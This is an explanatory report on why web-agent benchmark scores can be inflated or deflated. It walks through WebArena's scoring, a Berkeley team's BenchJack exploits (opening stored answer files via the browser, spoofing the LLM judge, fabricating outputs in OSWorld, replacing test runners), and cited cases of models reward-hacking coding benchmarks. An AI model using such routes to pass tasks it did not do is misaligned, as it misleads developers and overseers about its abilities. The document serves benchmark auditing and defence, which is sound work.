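# Validity of web-agent benchmark scores: privileged access, exploits and shortcuts in agent trajectories

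## How web-agent benchmarks produce a score

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites by reading pages and taking actions such as clicking, typing and opening addresses. In most current web agents, a large language model chooses each action. Developers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks such as finding an order in a shop's records or editing a project page. Each task has a procedure for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The headline result is the raw pass rate, the share of tasks that these procedures mark as passed. On WebArena, one of the best-known benchmarks, the best reported rate rose from about 14% in 2023 to about 75% in 2026.

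A pass rate can be too high or too low. An agent may pass a task it did not do, for instance by finding the stored answer, or fail a task it did correctly because the check was too narrow. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats a score as the output of a four-stage pipeline in which people construct the tasks, software records what the agent does, a checker scores the record, and a report condenses the results into a number. Errors can enter at every stage.

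### One WebArena task from start to score

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab site where programmers manage software projects, and the back-office system for an online store. The sites are filled with data sampled from real ones, and the benchmark also includes a map, a calculator, a scratchpad and a copy of English Wikipedia. Whoever runs the benchmark hosts everything on their own machines, and a script returns every site to the same starting state. Live sites change their content and block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, so two agents tested there a month apart would not face the same test.

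WebArena has 812 tasks, which its team wrote by filling in the blanks of 241 templates. A public configuration file lists the tasks, and Steel.dev, a company that sells browser infrastructure for agents, quotes several from the file on its *WebArena* score-tracking page. One task asks for the name of the customer with the most cancellations in the store's history. Its entry contains the instruction for the agent. The entry also gives the verifier, the program or model that decides whether an attempt passed, the reference answer ("Samantha Jones") and the comparison to apply.

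The harness is the software that runs the agent, provides its tools and records what happens. It opens a browser under a prepared user account and gives the agent the instruction and a first observation, which contains the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the current tab. The content can be a screenshot, the page's HTML, or an accessibility tree, which is a pared-down list of the page's elements with their roles and text. Each element has a number, so the agent can reply with an action such as "click [1582]". The agent can also hover, type, press keys, scroll, manage tabs, go back and forward, or go directly to any address.

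For the cancellations task, a competent agent would open the store's order list, filter for cancelled orders, count them by customer and reply with a name. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions. Once the agent stops, the verifier compares its reply with the reference and gives a score of 1 if the two are identical.

Zhou and colleagues also define this formally. The environment is a tuple ⟨S, A, O, T⟩ of states, actions, observations and a deterministic transition function T: S × A → S that gives the next state. A reward function r(a₁…aₙ, s₁…sₙ) scores the whole sequence of actions and intermediate states. In practice, two narrower functions compute the reward. For tasks that require a written answer, r_info(â, a*) compares the agent's answer â with the reference a*. For tasks that require reaching a page or making a change, r_prog(s) runs a program over the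 states. Each task scores one or zero, and the pass rate is the mean of these scores.

r_info depends only on the answer and the reference, not on the pages the agent visited. An agent that counted the cancellations therefore scores the same as one that copied the name from somewhere else.

### Three kinds of check

The simplest check compares the text of the agent's answer with a reference answer. WebArena has three ways to do this. The strictest, exact_match, requires an identical string. If the task were "Which customer bought the green garden hose in May?" and the reference were "Ana Ruiz", it would reject "The customer was Ana Ruiz". A looser one, must_include, accepts any answer that contains the reference, so it would accept that sentence, but also a list of every customer the shop has had. The third, fuzzy_match, uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing, so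 "2h58min" can match "2 hour 58 minutes". *WebArena Verified*, a re-audited edition of the benchmark with repaired checks, replaces substring matching with comparators that account for the type of answer.

A second check compares the browser's address at the end of the run with a stored one. Suppose a GitLab task is "Show me the open issues labelled 'bug' in the garden-planner project". An agent passes whether it reached the right page by clicking through the menus or by typing the address directly. Both would satisfy the user equally, but only clicking through the menus is good evidence that the agent can find its way around GitLab.

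For tasks that change something, the verifier inspects page content or stored data. Suppose the instruction is "Set the price of the copper kettle to 35 dollars". After the run, a small program called a locator retrieves the relevant content by querying the database, calling the site's API or selecting it on the page with JavaScript. The verifier then tests whether the price is 35. This method comes closest to checking what the user wanted, but it covers only what the task's writer thought to check. An agent that set the price and also deleted the product description would pass.

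None of these checks gives partial credit. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks for five reviews. An agent that retrieves four of them correctly scores zero, the same as an agent that retrieves none.

### Benchmarks on live websites

Other benchmarks run the agent on live websites. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136, according to Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*. The benchmark's makers don't control these sites' databases or page layouts, and the correct answer to a question such as which flight is cheapest on a given route can change by the hour. Checking the result against a stored string or with a database query therefore often doesn't work, so a person or a language model acting as an LLM judge reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent succeeded.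 Shahnovsky and Dror describe one method in which the judge model receives the agent's action trace with key screenshots and labels the run a success or a failure.

A judge of this kind can accept a sensible route that the script's writer didn't foresee. It can also be wrong, and Dong and colleagues argue that each added judge is another measuring instrument that somebody has to validate. Its verdict also depends on what the log contains. If the screenshot of the confirmation page is missing, the judge has to either accept the agent's claim that it made the booking or fail a run that may have succeeded.

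Benchmarks that use live websites are also subject to drift. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) notes that WebVoyager's use of the open web is more realistic, but that tasks can become impossible as other people's sites change. Dong and colleagues found some direct evidence of this when they reviewed recorded failures. In 5 of 23 failures from AssistantBench, a set of open-web questions, the environment had blocked the agent, for example with a dead search engine or a CAPTCHA wall. They found no such case among 23 failures from WebArena, which is self-hosted. The samples are small, but self-hosting should produce this kind of difference.

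The two designs also differ in what outside help counts as legitimate. The operator of a closed copy can restrict the agent's network access, and any outside information is then clearly disallowed. On the live web, looking things up is part of the task, and the same kind of search that finds a museum's opening hours can also return a published copy of the benchmark's answers.

### What a pass is supposed to mean

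A pass rate of 60% suggests that the agent can do roughly 60% of this sort of work. That is true only if the agent got its results through the ability under test, which for WebArena means finding, reading and operating things on websites. The verifier mostly checks the end state rather than how the agent reached it, on the assumption that an agent would normally get there by doing the task.

It is reasonable to assume that an agent that reaches the right outcome did the work. Zhou and colleagues adopted outcome checks because the older method, comparing an agent's clicks with a reference sequence, ignores other valid solutions, and most web tasks have several. For an ordinary agent on an ordinary task, doing the work is also usually the easiest way to get the right answer. The assumption can fail on tasks where another way is easier.

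WebArena deliberately includes some tasks that have no solution, such as finding the contact number of a shop whose site does not give one. The expected reply to these tasks is "N/A". The percentages that Zhou and colleagues report imply that there are 36 such tasks, so an agent that answered "N/A" to everything would pass about 4% of the benchmark without opening a page.

GPT-4 came close to this in the original experiments. When the prompt told it to stop at tasks it believed impossible, it passed 28 of the 36 impossible tasks, but it also declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. A system that gave up at that rate regardless of the task would pass about 20 of the 36, so it is hard to tell how many of the 28 GPT-4 passed because it recognized that the information was missing.

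An unearned pass is a recorded pass that does not reflect the intended ability. A wrong failure is an attempt marked as failed even though the agent did the task or the task itself was broken. A raw pass rate does not distinguish these errors from real successes and failures, so auditors have to review the trajectories and label each run.

### Exploits, shortcuts and exposures

Some vocabulary helps here, because "cheating" covers too many different things.

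The evaluation plane is the part of a benchmark that configures tasks, holds reference answers and computes scores. It is separate from the websites the agent is meant to use. In the cancellations task, the order list is part of the website, and a real employee of the store would have access to it. The configuration file and the verifier belong to the evaluation plane, which an employee would never come across.

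Privileged information is information about the answer or the check that an ordinary user of the website would not have. The name "Samantha Jones" in the configuration file is privileged, and the agent can reach it if its browser can open files on the machine that stores the configuration file. The same name is not privileged when it appears at the top of a tally of cancelled orders, because an ordinary user could find it that way.

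A verifier exploit is an action that makes the verifier record a pass even though the agent hasn't done the task. In the copper kettle example, suppose the check only looked for the text "35.00" somewhere on the product page. An agent could then pass by posting a customer review containing "35.00", without changing the price.

Shortcuts are a wider class that includes any way to pass a task without using the ability it was meant to test, whether or not a rule forbids it. For example, if a task asks the agent to look up a city's founding date in the Wikipedia copy, and the language model learned the date in training, the agent can answer without looking it up. The pass is then no evidence that the agent can navigate the web, even though the agent did nothing wrong. The categories overlap, since an agent that reads a stored answer both uses privileged information and takes a shortcut. None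 of them requires the agent to intend deception.

An exposure is a shortcut or exploit that the benchmark makes available, whether or not any agent has used it. Researchers can demonstrate one by writing a script that gets passing scores without doing the tasks. This shows how far scores on the benchmark could be inflated, but showing that a published score was inflated requires a trajectory in which an agent used the exposure. An exposure can cover every task in a benchmark without having affected any result on the leaderboard, while a narrow one can distort the whole leaderboard if every agent uses it by accident during normal work.

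### Scores since 2023, and what they belong to

The figures below are for the full set of 812 tasks, except the human one, which comes from a sample.

| System | Pass rate | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to stop at impossible tasks | 11.70% | Zhou and colleagues |
| GPT-4, without that instruction | 14.41% | Zhou and colleagues |
| SteP | 33.5% | Steel.dev |
| OpenAI Operator | 58.1% | Steel.dev |
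| IBM CUGA | 61.7% | Steel.dev |
| OpAgent | 71.6% | Steel.dev |
| WebTactix, using DeepSeek v3.2 | 74.3% | Steel.dev |
| cotomi Act | 75.7% | NEC, its developer |
| Humans, on a sample | 78.24% | Zhou and colleagues |

The highest system score in the table is the one Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues reported in *cotomi Act* (May 2026) for their own browser agent at NEC. In mid-November 2026, Steel.dev's tracker still ranked WebTactix first and did not have cotomi Act in the top three.

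Oyamada and colleagues also report 80.4% on the subset of tasks that humans had attempted, against a human rate of 78.2%. This lead is weak evidence, since it amounts to about four of the 179 tasks they count in the subset. The human rate comes from five computer science graduate students, and Zhou and colleagues describe a sample of 170 tasks, not 179. About half of the human failures came from misread instructions, incomplete answers and half-finished actions, so a careful person could score higher than 78%.

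The NEC team also distrusted the automatic scorer, which they found marked some successes as failures and some failures as successes, affecting a non-trivial fraction of tasks. Three annotators therefore checked its verdicts by hand. The result is probably more accurate, but it is a different measurement from a score produced by WebArena's checks alone.

These scores also depend on the prompt and the harness, not just the language model. The first two rows of the table use the same GPT-4, which completed 22 more tasks when one instruction was removed from the prompt. Oyamada and colleagues tested the effect of the harness more cleanly. They ran one open model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, three times on 82 tasks from WebArena Verified and varied only how the harness presented pages and history. When the harness added plain-language descriptions of what had changed on the page, the success rate rose from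 40.6% to 53.3%. Systems also differ in the help their developers write into the prompt. According to Oyamada and colleagues, SteP, Operator, CUGA and OpAgent had site-specific hints about menus and navigation, while cotomi Act had only clarifications about the format of answers.

Scores on *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark in the same line, vary widely across combinations of model and harness. With the GenericAgent harness, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and its open Gemma4 31B both scored 30.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT 6.1 Sol in Codex, two harnesses built for programming, both scored 62.3%. Because both the model and the harness differ between these pairs of results, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to each. However, the tie between Google's flagship and a 31-billion-parameter open model suggests that GenericAgent limited Gemini's score. Sometimes the separate contributions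 of model and harness are not even well defined. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of agents whose developers train the model on fresh attempts inside their own harness, so that each is fitted to the other.

Finally, a score depends on the version of the benchmark. *CI4A* (2026), which tests a new way for agents to operate page components, rebuilt WebArena's pages with a different interface library. The layout and content stayed the same, but the page structure that an agent reads became deeper and more complex. *Web$hell* (2026) covers 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified, because the team could not download the Wikipedia data for the other 23. Those 23 tasks are 2.8% of the benchmark, twice the gap between the scores of cotomi Act and WebTactix.

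## WebArena: answer files the agent's browser could open

WebArena stores the reference answer to each task in a file. In 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent could open these files in the browser it was meant to use for the task. With the answers and some further help, the team passed all 812 tasks without doing any of them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this exploit and nine others that the team built with BenchJack, its tool for auditing benchmarks.

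The team replaced the language model with a script that sent the harness a prepared series of actions on every task. The 812 passes therefore show that the benchmark was vulnerable, not that a model chose to cheat.

### How the answers came within reach

The exploit combines three design choices that look fairly harmless separately.

WebArena's task files are on the same machine that runs the harness and the agent's browser. Keeping the instruction and the answer in one file was convenient because the harness needs the instruction to start the task and the verifier needs the answer to score it.

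WebArena controls the browser with Playwright, a standard browser automation tool that can open local files as well as web pages. An agent can go directly to any address, because people can do that in a browser. Nothing restricted those addresses to the test websites.

The verifier relies on what the agent's session presents, so an agent that read "Samantha Jones" in the task's file and replied with that name would pass the cancellations task.

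This would be harder for a real agent than it was for the script, because the agent would have to work out where the files are and which one belongs to its current task. Neither the instruction nor the observation normally includes that information. Wang and colleagues concede that some of their exploits might be hard for models to construct in practice.

### What the files give away for each check

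For a text check, the file contains the expected reply, so the agent only has to copy it. For an address check, the file contains the target address, so the agent can go there and stop without searching the site for the page.

Page-content checks are harder to cheat. The file lists the text the verifier checks for, but that text still has to appear where the verifier reads it. The team's exploit used a stub site, a fake version of the real website that contains the required text. Wang and colleagues describe this step in one line and don't explain how an agent with only a browser would set up such a site. A fake page might satisfy a check that reads whatever page is open at the end, but it should not affect one that queries the shop's own database for the price of the copper kettle.

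To pass the tasks that use an LLM judge, the team's script had to tamper with the judging. WebArena uses a judge for fuzzy_match comparisons and, when a task is impossible, to compare the agent's explanation with a stored one. The harness sent the judge's requests to the same server as the agent's. The script was acting as that server, so it also received the judge's requests and replied that the texts matched. An agent under test can't do this because it can't reply for the judge.

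The tampering was probably unnecessary for most of these tasks, because an agent that copied the stored answer would give an unmodified judge two identical texts to compare. Wang and colleagues also found that WebArena inserts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends, so an answer worded as an instruction could influence the verdict. Their 812 passes did not rely on this flaw, because the script kept the prompt from reaching a real judge.

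The result is better supported for the 335 of the 812 tasks that use only a text check, because an agent that found the right file could pass nearly all of them with ordinary browser actions. The other 477 use an address check, a page-content check or a combination of checks. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of these depended on the stub site, so "all 812" is an upper limit on what an agent confined to its browser could have passed.

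### A second weakness in the text-only tasks

Scoring for the 335 text-only tasks would be weak even if no agent could open a local file. Wang and colleagues found that in many configurations, exact_match accepts any reply that contains the reference answer, just as must_include does.

Many WebArena questions have very short answers. If the reference answer to "How many orders are pending?" is "6", a reply that lists every whole number up to 999 contains it. Adding "yes", "no" and "n/a" covers many other questions, so one fixed reply can pass dozens of tasks without the agent opening a page or reading the question.

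After the team blocked local files and limited the length of replies, the fixed reply still passed 52 of the 812 tasks (6.4%). The share is small, but exploiting this flaw doesn't require access to the evaluation plane, and an honest agent could benefit from it by accident. For example, an agent that is unsure whether the answer is 6 or 7 may get full credit by mentioning both.

### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

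BenchJack takes a folder of benchmark code, a repository URL, or just a benchmark's name, from which it finds and downloads the code. It then directs a coding agent (Claude Code in the study) through the audit. The coding agent first reads the code to find out how scoring works, where the reference answers are, and where the tested agent's output reaches the verifier. It also lists every task. Conventional code scanners search for known dangerous patterns, such as places where the verifier runs text as code.

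Next, the coding agent looks for eight classes of flaw, which Wang and colleagues derived from earlier incidents of benchmark cheating.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent can alter the place where the verifier works | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in a container where files the agent added survive |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public code repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
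| Remote code execution | The verifier runs the agent's output as code | AgentBench treats some replies as Python |
| Judge prompt injection | The agent's reply can pose as instructions to the LLM judge | WebArena's judge prompt |
| Weak string matching | The check accepts text that only contains the answer | WebArena's must_include |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code skips a check or mishandles an error | MLE-bench does not treat some crashes of its grader as failures |
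| Trusting untrusted output | The verifier relies on results that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads a score file that the agent can write in advance |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not need | An AgentBench container can control the machine that hosts it |

These flaws can reinforce one another. For instance, unrestricted internet access may be harmless until somebody publishes the answers. The team turned the classes into a checklist of 30 questions for people who build benchmarks. One item is a test that takes little effort and could be used on any benchmark. It runs an agent that returns only empty replies and treats every task the agent passes as flawed.

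BenchJack confirms its findings by building an exploit and running it. The exploit has to start the benchmark through its official entry point and use a normal harness. It can't modify the benchmark beforehand, and it may use only information a model could observe and actions a model could take. BenchJack then checks the exploit against these rules, corrects it where necessary and records which tasks it passed.

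This makes BenchJack's findings more reliable than a list of suspicious lines of code. But the same coding agent builds the exploit and checks it. The check was evidently imperfect, because it accepted a WebArena exploit that involves answering the judge's questions, which a tested model could not do.

### Results on ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues, whose counts appear below, ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks, patched each one, and then ran BenchJack again to look for a way around the patches.

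| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks passed by the exploit | Tasks passed after one round of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Websites | 812 of 812 | 52 |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 369 of 369 | 29 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 731 of 731 | 171 |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 300 of 903 | 135 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 500 of 500 | 400 |
| NetArena | Computer networks | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 |
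| Terminal-Bench | Command line | 241 of 241 | 228 |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 79 of 88 | 79 |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | 74 of 75 | 74 |
| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 17 of 17 | 17 |

The Terminal-Bench row contains an unexplained discrepancy, since the same paper elsewhere lists that benchmark as having 89 tasks.

BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in total. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task account for the near-perfect scores. The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how far somebody could inflate its scores, because one readable folder of answers can be enough to pass almost every task, while dozens of faulty tasks might add only a few points.

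### OSWorld and GAIA

Earlier figures from the same project are still circulating. In April, Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's exploit scored 73% on OSWorld and about 98% on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants.

In the later paper, the exploit passes all 369 OSWorld tasks, so the April figure of 73% doesn't mean that about a quarter of the benchmark was secure. Buntz doesn't explain the 73%, but it probably reflects an early version of the exploit that didn't yet work on every task.

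The details of the later exploit support this reading. OSWorld gives the agent a virtual machine with a desktop, and the verifier inspects that machine to decide whether the agent succeeded. On about 300 tasks, the agent could place the expected file or output where the verifier would look. Another 30 tasks are impossible by design, and on these the verifier passed any agent whose last action was to declare failure. On one other task, the agent could run code on the verifier's machine and overwrite the scores of all the other tasks.

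A WebArena agent controls only a browser, so it can mostly just get the answers, while an OSWorld agent controls the whole computer that the verifier inspects and can fabricate the evidence. Fabrication is harder to fix because a desktop benchmark has to let the agent change the desktop. The team's first patch for the impossible tasks accepted a declaration of failure only after the agent had taken three other actions. An agent that waited three times and then declared failure still passed 29 of these tasks.

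Much less evidence supports the 98% figure for GAIA than the other two figures. Buntz gives no method for it, and GAIA is not among the ten benchmarks in the later paper.

### Separating the agent from the verifier

Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the data the verifier reads comes from a different user account, process or container than the agent's.

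In Terminal-Bench, the agent has administrator rights in the same container where the tests later run. The team's patch wrapped the test output in a secret random marker so the agent could not forge it from outside. But the agent could still replace the program that runs the tests, which put its forged results inside the marker. The new exploit passed 228 of 241 tasks. SWE-bench Pro's patch read the test results outside the container, cut off the network and made the working folder read-only to the agent. The new exploit passed 171 of 731 tasks, all of them in Python projects.

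WebArena was easier to repair because its agent has no command line and shares no container with the verifier. Access to local files was a single gap in an otherwise reasonable separation between the two. The team blocked local files in the browser and moved the answers into separate files. After that, the only exploit BenchJack found was the fixed reply described above, and after at most two more rounds of patching it found none.

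That last result means only that BenchJack stopped finding exploits, and others may remain. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) tested BenchJack on three other benchmarks against exploits that people had already confirmed, and it found between 23% and 94% of them, depending on the benchmark. They were promoting a rival tool, which found 77% to 100%, but two of them had also worked on BenchJack, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

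An isolated verifier also can't detect a stolen answer. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to match telecom records that referred to the same entity. One agent downloaded the hidden labels and converted them into the required format, while another analyzed the data it was given. An isolated verifier, working as designed, gave both full marks. Isolation wouldn't catch an agent that copies "Samantha Jones" from a WebArena file either, because the agent submits a correct answer through the proper channel.

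A benchmark therefore has to prevent the agent from reading the answers as well as from interfering with the check. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a newer agent benchmark, has a strict rule that the agent's prompt must not contain reference answers, scoring rubrics or any description of the checks. WebArena's prompts didn't contain the answers either, but the answers leaked through one of the agent's tools, so such a rule has to cover everything the tools can reach.

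### Exposure is not evidence of use

None of this shows that a published WebArena score was inflated. Wang and colleagues say they did not show frontier models using these exploits in normal evaluation runs.

An agent that read the answer file on every task should score far higher than 75.7%, the best result reported so far, so none of the leading systems is likely to have used the files throughout. Occasional use would not be detectable from the total score, but anyone could find it by searching a system's published trajectories for local file addresses, because a trajectory records every address the agent opens.

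Whether an agent can open the answer files also depends on its harness. Amazon's toolkit for building browser agents, Nova Act, blocks local files by default, and developers have to list the file paths an agent may open, according to AWS's *Nova Act SDK security options*. An agent that ran WebArena with those default settings could not have opened the answer files in its browser, whatever WebArena's own harness allowed.

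There is good evidence that models exploit other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that scored 81.4% on SWE-bench but copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's history. They also cite METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring in more than 30% of runs. These findings come from programming tasks, where agents have a command line and can easily explore the file system. They make it plausible that a capable web agent would use a stored answer if it found one, but a web agent has fewer ways to find one.

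Wang and colleagues use these incidents to argue for auditing benchmarks before running agents on them. A monitor that reads trajectories can find a flaw only after an agent has exploited it, and by then the score may already be public. Monitoring also costs money on every run, and they cite several studies in which monitors missed exploits or models' written reasoning did not reflect what the models were doing. They add that agents tend to settle on the easiest way to a high score. If so, a flaw that no agent uses today is likely to matter once agents are good enough to find it.

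Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that an audit of this kind can't show which scores to distrust, because scanning lists what a benchmark permits, while trajectories show which opportunities agents took and so which flaws affected real scores. Their audit of recorded passes included SWE-bench Pro, where BenchJack's exploit passed every task. They confirmed deliberate exploitation on 0% to 73% of the tasks they compared, depending on the model.

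BenchJack also has much more information than a tested agent because it reads the benchmark's source code. Luo and colleagues mention another study in which the attacker worked from the task description alone and could exploit 16% of 1,968 tasks. That study covered a different selection of benchmarks, so its result isn't directly comparable to BenchJack's nearly 100%. Still, the gap suggests that an agent couldn't find many of BenchJack's exploits without seeing the code.

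Transcripts can also miss exploits. Zheng and colleagues tried to distinguish runs that used an exploit from runs that were only exposed to one. A detector that read only the transcripts was right 36% of the time, while their own system, which also had records from the machines running the test, was right 96% of the time. In WebArena, a transcript would show the agent opening the answer files, but it would not show the tampering with the judge, because that happened outside the agent's session.

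The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces two language models, found that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating, through solutions left in project histories or available by web search. The developers removed the histories, ran their models and found no significant cheating in the trajectories. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what the models would have done on the original benchmarks, because removing the histories had closed one of the main ways to cheat.

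Trajectories are better evidence than a scan for judging a particular WebArena score, but a benchmark's makers have no trajectories before release, so a scan is the best they can do at that stage. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, uses both methods. Its team instructed agents to attack the tasks during construction, and later had language models read every leaderboard run for exploit attempts and people check each finding. The team counted an attempt only when the agent's commands showed its purpose. It did not require the agent to admit that purpose in its reasoning, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal.

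### Whether the route is still open

It is unclear whether WebArena's maintainers have adopted the Berkeley team's fix, because Wang and colleagues describe their patches as "merged or proposed" without saying which applies to WebArena. As late as October, *Secure-CUA* (2026), a study of how to protect agents from untrusted content, used 400 WebArena tasks with the original checks. The old scoring code is therefore still in use, but we don't know whether the browser in those tests could open local files.

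Switching to *WebArena Verified* solves part of the problem. Its stricter comparison of answers should reject a list of a thousand numbers. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), it also scores many tasks by the network requests the browser sends. To pass a task that changes a price, the agent would have to send the shop the right request, so a fake page with the right text should fail. Neither change stops an agent from reading a stored answer and repeating it. Preventing that requires either blocking the browser from opening local files or keeping the answer files on a machine the browser can't reach.

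Not everyone who uses the benchmark runs the improved checks, either. *Securing Web Agents* found that some of WebArena Verified's checks did not work with its agent, which acts through programming interfaces instead of a browser. It built its own scoring harness, which gave an agent credit if any applicable check accepted the result. This was a reasonable way to compare two very different agents, but it means a score labelled "WebArena" may come from the original checks, the repaired ones or a mixture. Teams that run any of these versions can test for the file route by trying to open a local file from the agent's browser before the evaluation starts.

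## WebVoyager: re-measuring scores on live websites

WebVoyager runs agents on public websites. The problems with its scores are more ordinary than WebArena's answer files. Pages change, developers leave out tasks, and someone has to decide what counts as success. OpenAI reported that its browser agent Operator passed 87% of WebVoyager's tasks. Two other teams later tested Operator and measured 61% on new tasks and 69% on a revised version of the benchmark.

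### How WebVoyager works

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark and an agent of the same name. The benchmark has 40 to 45 tasks for each of 15 websites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub, Google Flights and Google Search. One task is to find the price of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 on Amazon. The team adapted examples from Mind2Web, an older collection of web tasks, used GPT-4 Turbo to generate most of the tasks from them, and checked that the answers were on the sites.

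The agent receives screenshots with a number on each clickable element. It can click, type, scroll, wait, go back, give an answer or jump to a search engine, and it has at most 15 steps. He and colleagues included the search-engine action for agents that get stuck on a site, so the rules allowed agents to use a search engine.

Only 22.3% of the tasks have a reference answer that He et al. considered stable even in the short term. The others are open-ended, have too many correct answers to list, or have answers that change over time. They therefore relied mainly on people to read the full trajectory and decide whether the agent had succeeded. By that measure, their agent passed 59.1% of the tasks.

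They also tried language models as judges, giving each one the task, the agent's answer and the screenshots. The table shows how three judges scored the same runs.

| Judge | Agent using GPT-4V | Agent using GPT-4o | Agent using Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.1% | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 64.1% | 55.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.1% | 54.9% | 61.6% |

Each judge gave the highest score to the agent that used the same model as the judge. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-4V also passed more runs when it saw every screenshot (58.3%) than when it saw only the last one (47.7%). A developer can therefore gain or lose up to ten points through the choice of judge alone.

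### Why developers' scores are hard to compare

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) compares how developers ran the benchmark. The table shows part of that comparison. The details for Operator come from OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025).

| Agent | Tasks used | Judge | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur | 643 | Model, one screenshot | 53% |
| Runner H | Unknown | Model, five screenshots | 67% |
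| Agent-E | 643 | One person | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | Model, then a full check by people | 82% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown | Three people, majority vote | 83.5% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Model | 85.8% |
| Operator | 608 | GPT-4o | 87% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Model, then people for runs not marked as successes | 89% |

Some filtering is unavoidable because more than 75 of the tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed. Some developers moved the dates forward, which can change the difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. Others removed tasks, but according to Akkil and colleagues, many of the 55 tasks that Browser Use excluded as impossible were only difficult. Skyvern's developers reworded some tasks, for example by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars where the original required five.

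Counting every removed task as a failure gives a rough limit on the effect of removing tasks. Skyvern would then score about 85%, Operator 82% and Browser Use 81%, which reverses their order. This is too harsh, since some of the removed tasks were broken. Still, it shows that the choice of tasks could account for the few points separating these agents, but not for a fall from 87% to 61%.

Browser Use's scoring had another bias. Its developers used a model to label each run as a success, a failure or unknown, and people reviewed only the failures and unknowns, so they could correct runs wrongly marked as failures but not runs wrongly marked as successes. In *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, Zunic reports a score of 89.1% on 586 tasks (two fewer than Akkil and colleagues count) and says the team slightly changed the benchmark's code and prompts.

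Blocked pages are another source of variation in scores. The WebVoyager team tried to avoid sites with CAPTCHAs, but Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now sometimes show them. The Wilbur and Agent-E teams counted a blocked page as a failure, while most other developers don't say how they handled one. If a developer reruns blocked attempts until one gets through, the agent effectively gets extra chances. OpenAI reports a single attempt per task, but it allowed up to 200 steps, compared with 15 in the original experiments.

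The location a test is run from also matters, because ESPN's home page shows different sports in different countries and European visitors often have to dismiss a cookie notice first. Agent-E's developers ran their tests from India and Runner H's from the United States, but most developers don't say where they ran theirs.

OpenAI warns that WebVoyager results may not be directly comparable, because different teams tested at different times and removed different tasks. Leaderboards tend to omit such warnings. Steel.dev's *WebVoyager* page, for example, ranks OpenAI's Operator and an agent called Kura joint eighth at 87%, although OpenAI used 608 tasks and Kura's developers used 602.

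A more serious mismatch appears in *WebSight* (Bhathal and Gupta, 2025), which describes an agent that works only from screenshots. Bhathal and Gupta tested it on 50 WebVoyager tasks because they had limited computing resources, and it passed 34 (68%). Their results table puts this figure next to scores from around 600 tasks, including Runner H's 67%. One more failure would have lowered WebSight's score to 66%, below Runner H's. The subset excluded outdated tasks, so it was not a random sample. Treating it as one gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 79%.

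Bhathal and Gupta disclose that they used a subset of WebVoyager. But they base their claim to beat OpenAI on a score of 61.0% for Operator, while OpenAI reports 87% on WebVoyager. The lower figure may have come from a different benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, where Operator scored 61.3%.

### How far a search engine gets

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, suspected that many WebVoyager tasks required little work on the websites. To test this, they built a simple agent that writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there. It can't fill in a form, set a filter or do anything else on the site. They ran it on 100 tasks spread across WebVoyager's 15 sites, checked the results by hand and found that it passed 51.

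Search is a shortcut on any task meant to test navigation, because an agent that finds a Coursera page through Google hasn't shown that it can use Coursera's menus and filters. The pass is still legitimate if the score is meant to measure useful answers rather than skill at operating websites.

The 51% also includes some tasks that were meant to be solved by searching. Google Search is one of the benchmark's 15 sites, so it probably supplied six or seven of the 100 tasks. The result depends on the search tool. In the original experiments, a version of GPT-4 that relied on Bing passed only 30.8% of the tasks, which He et al. attribute mainly to its inability to open sites such as Apple and Amazon directly.

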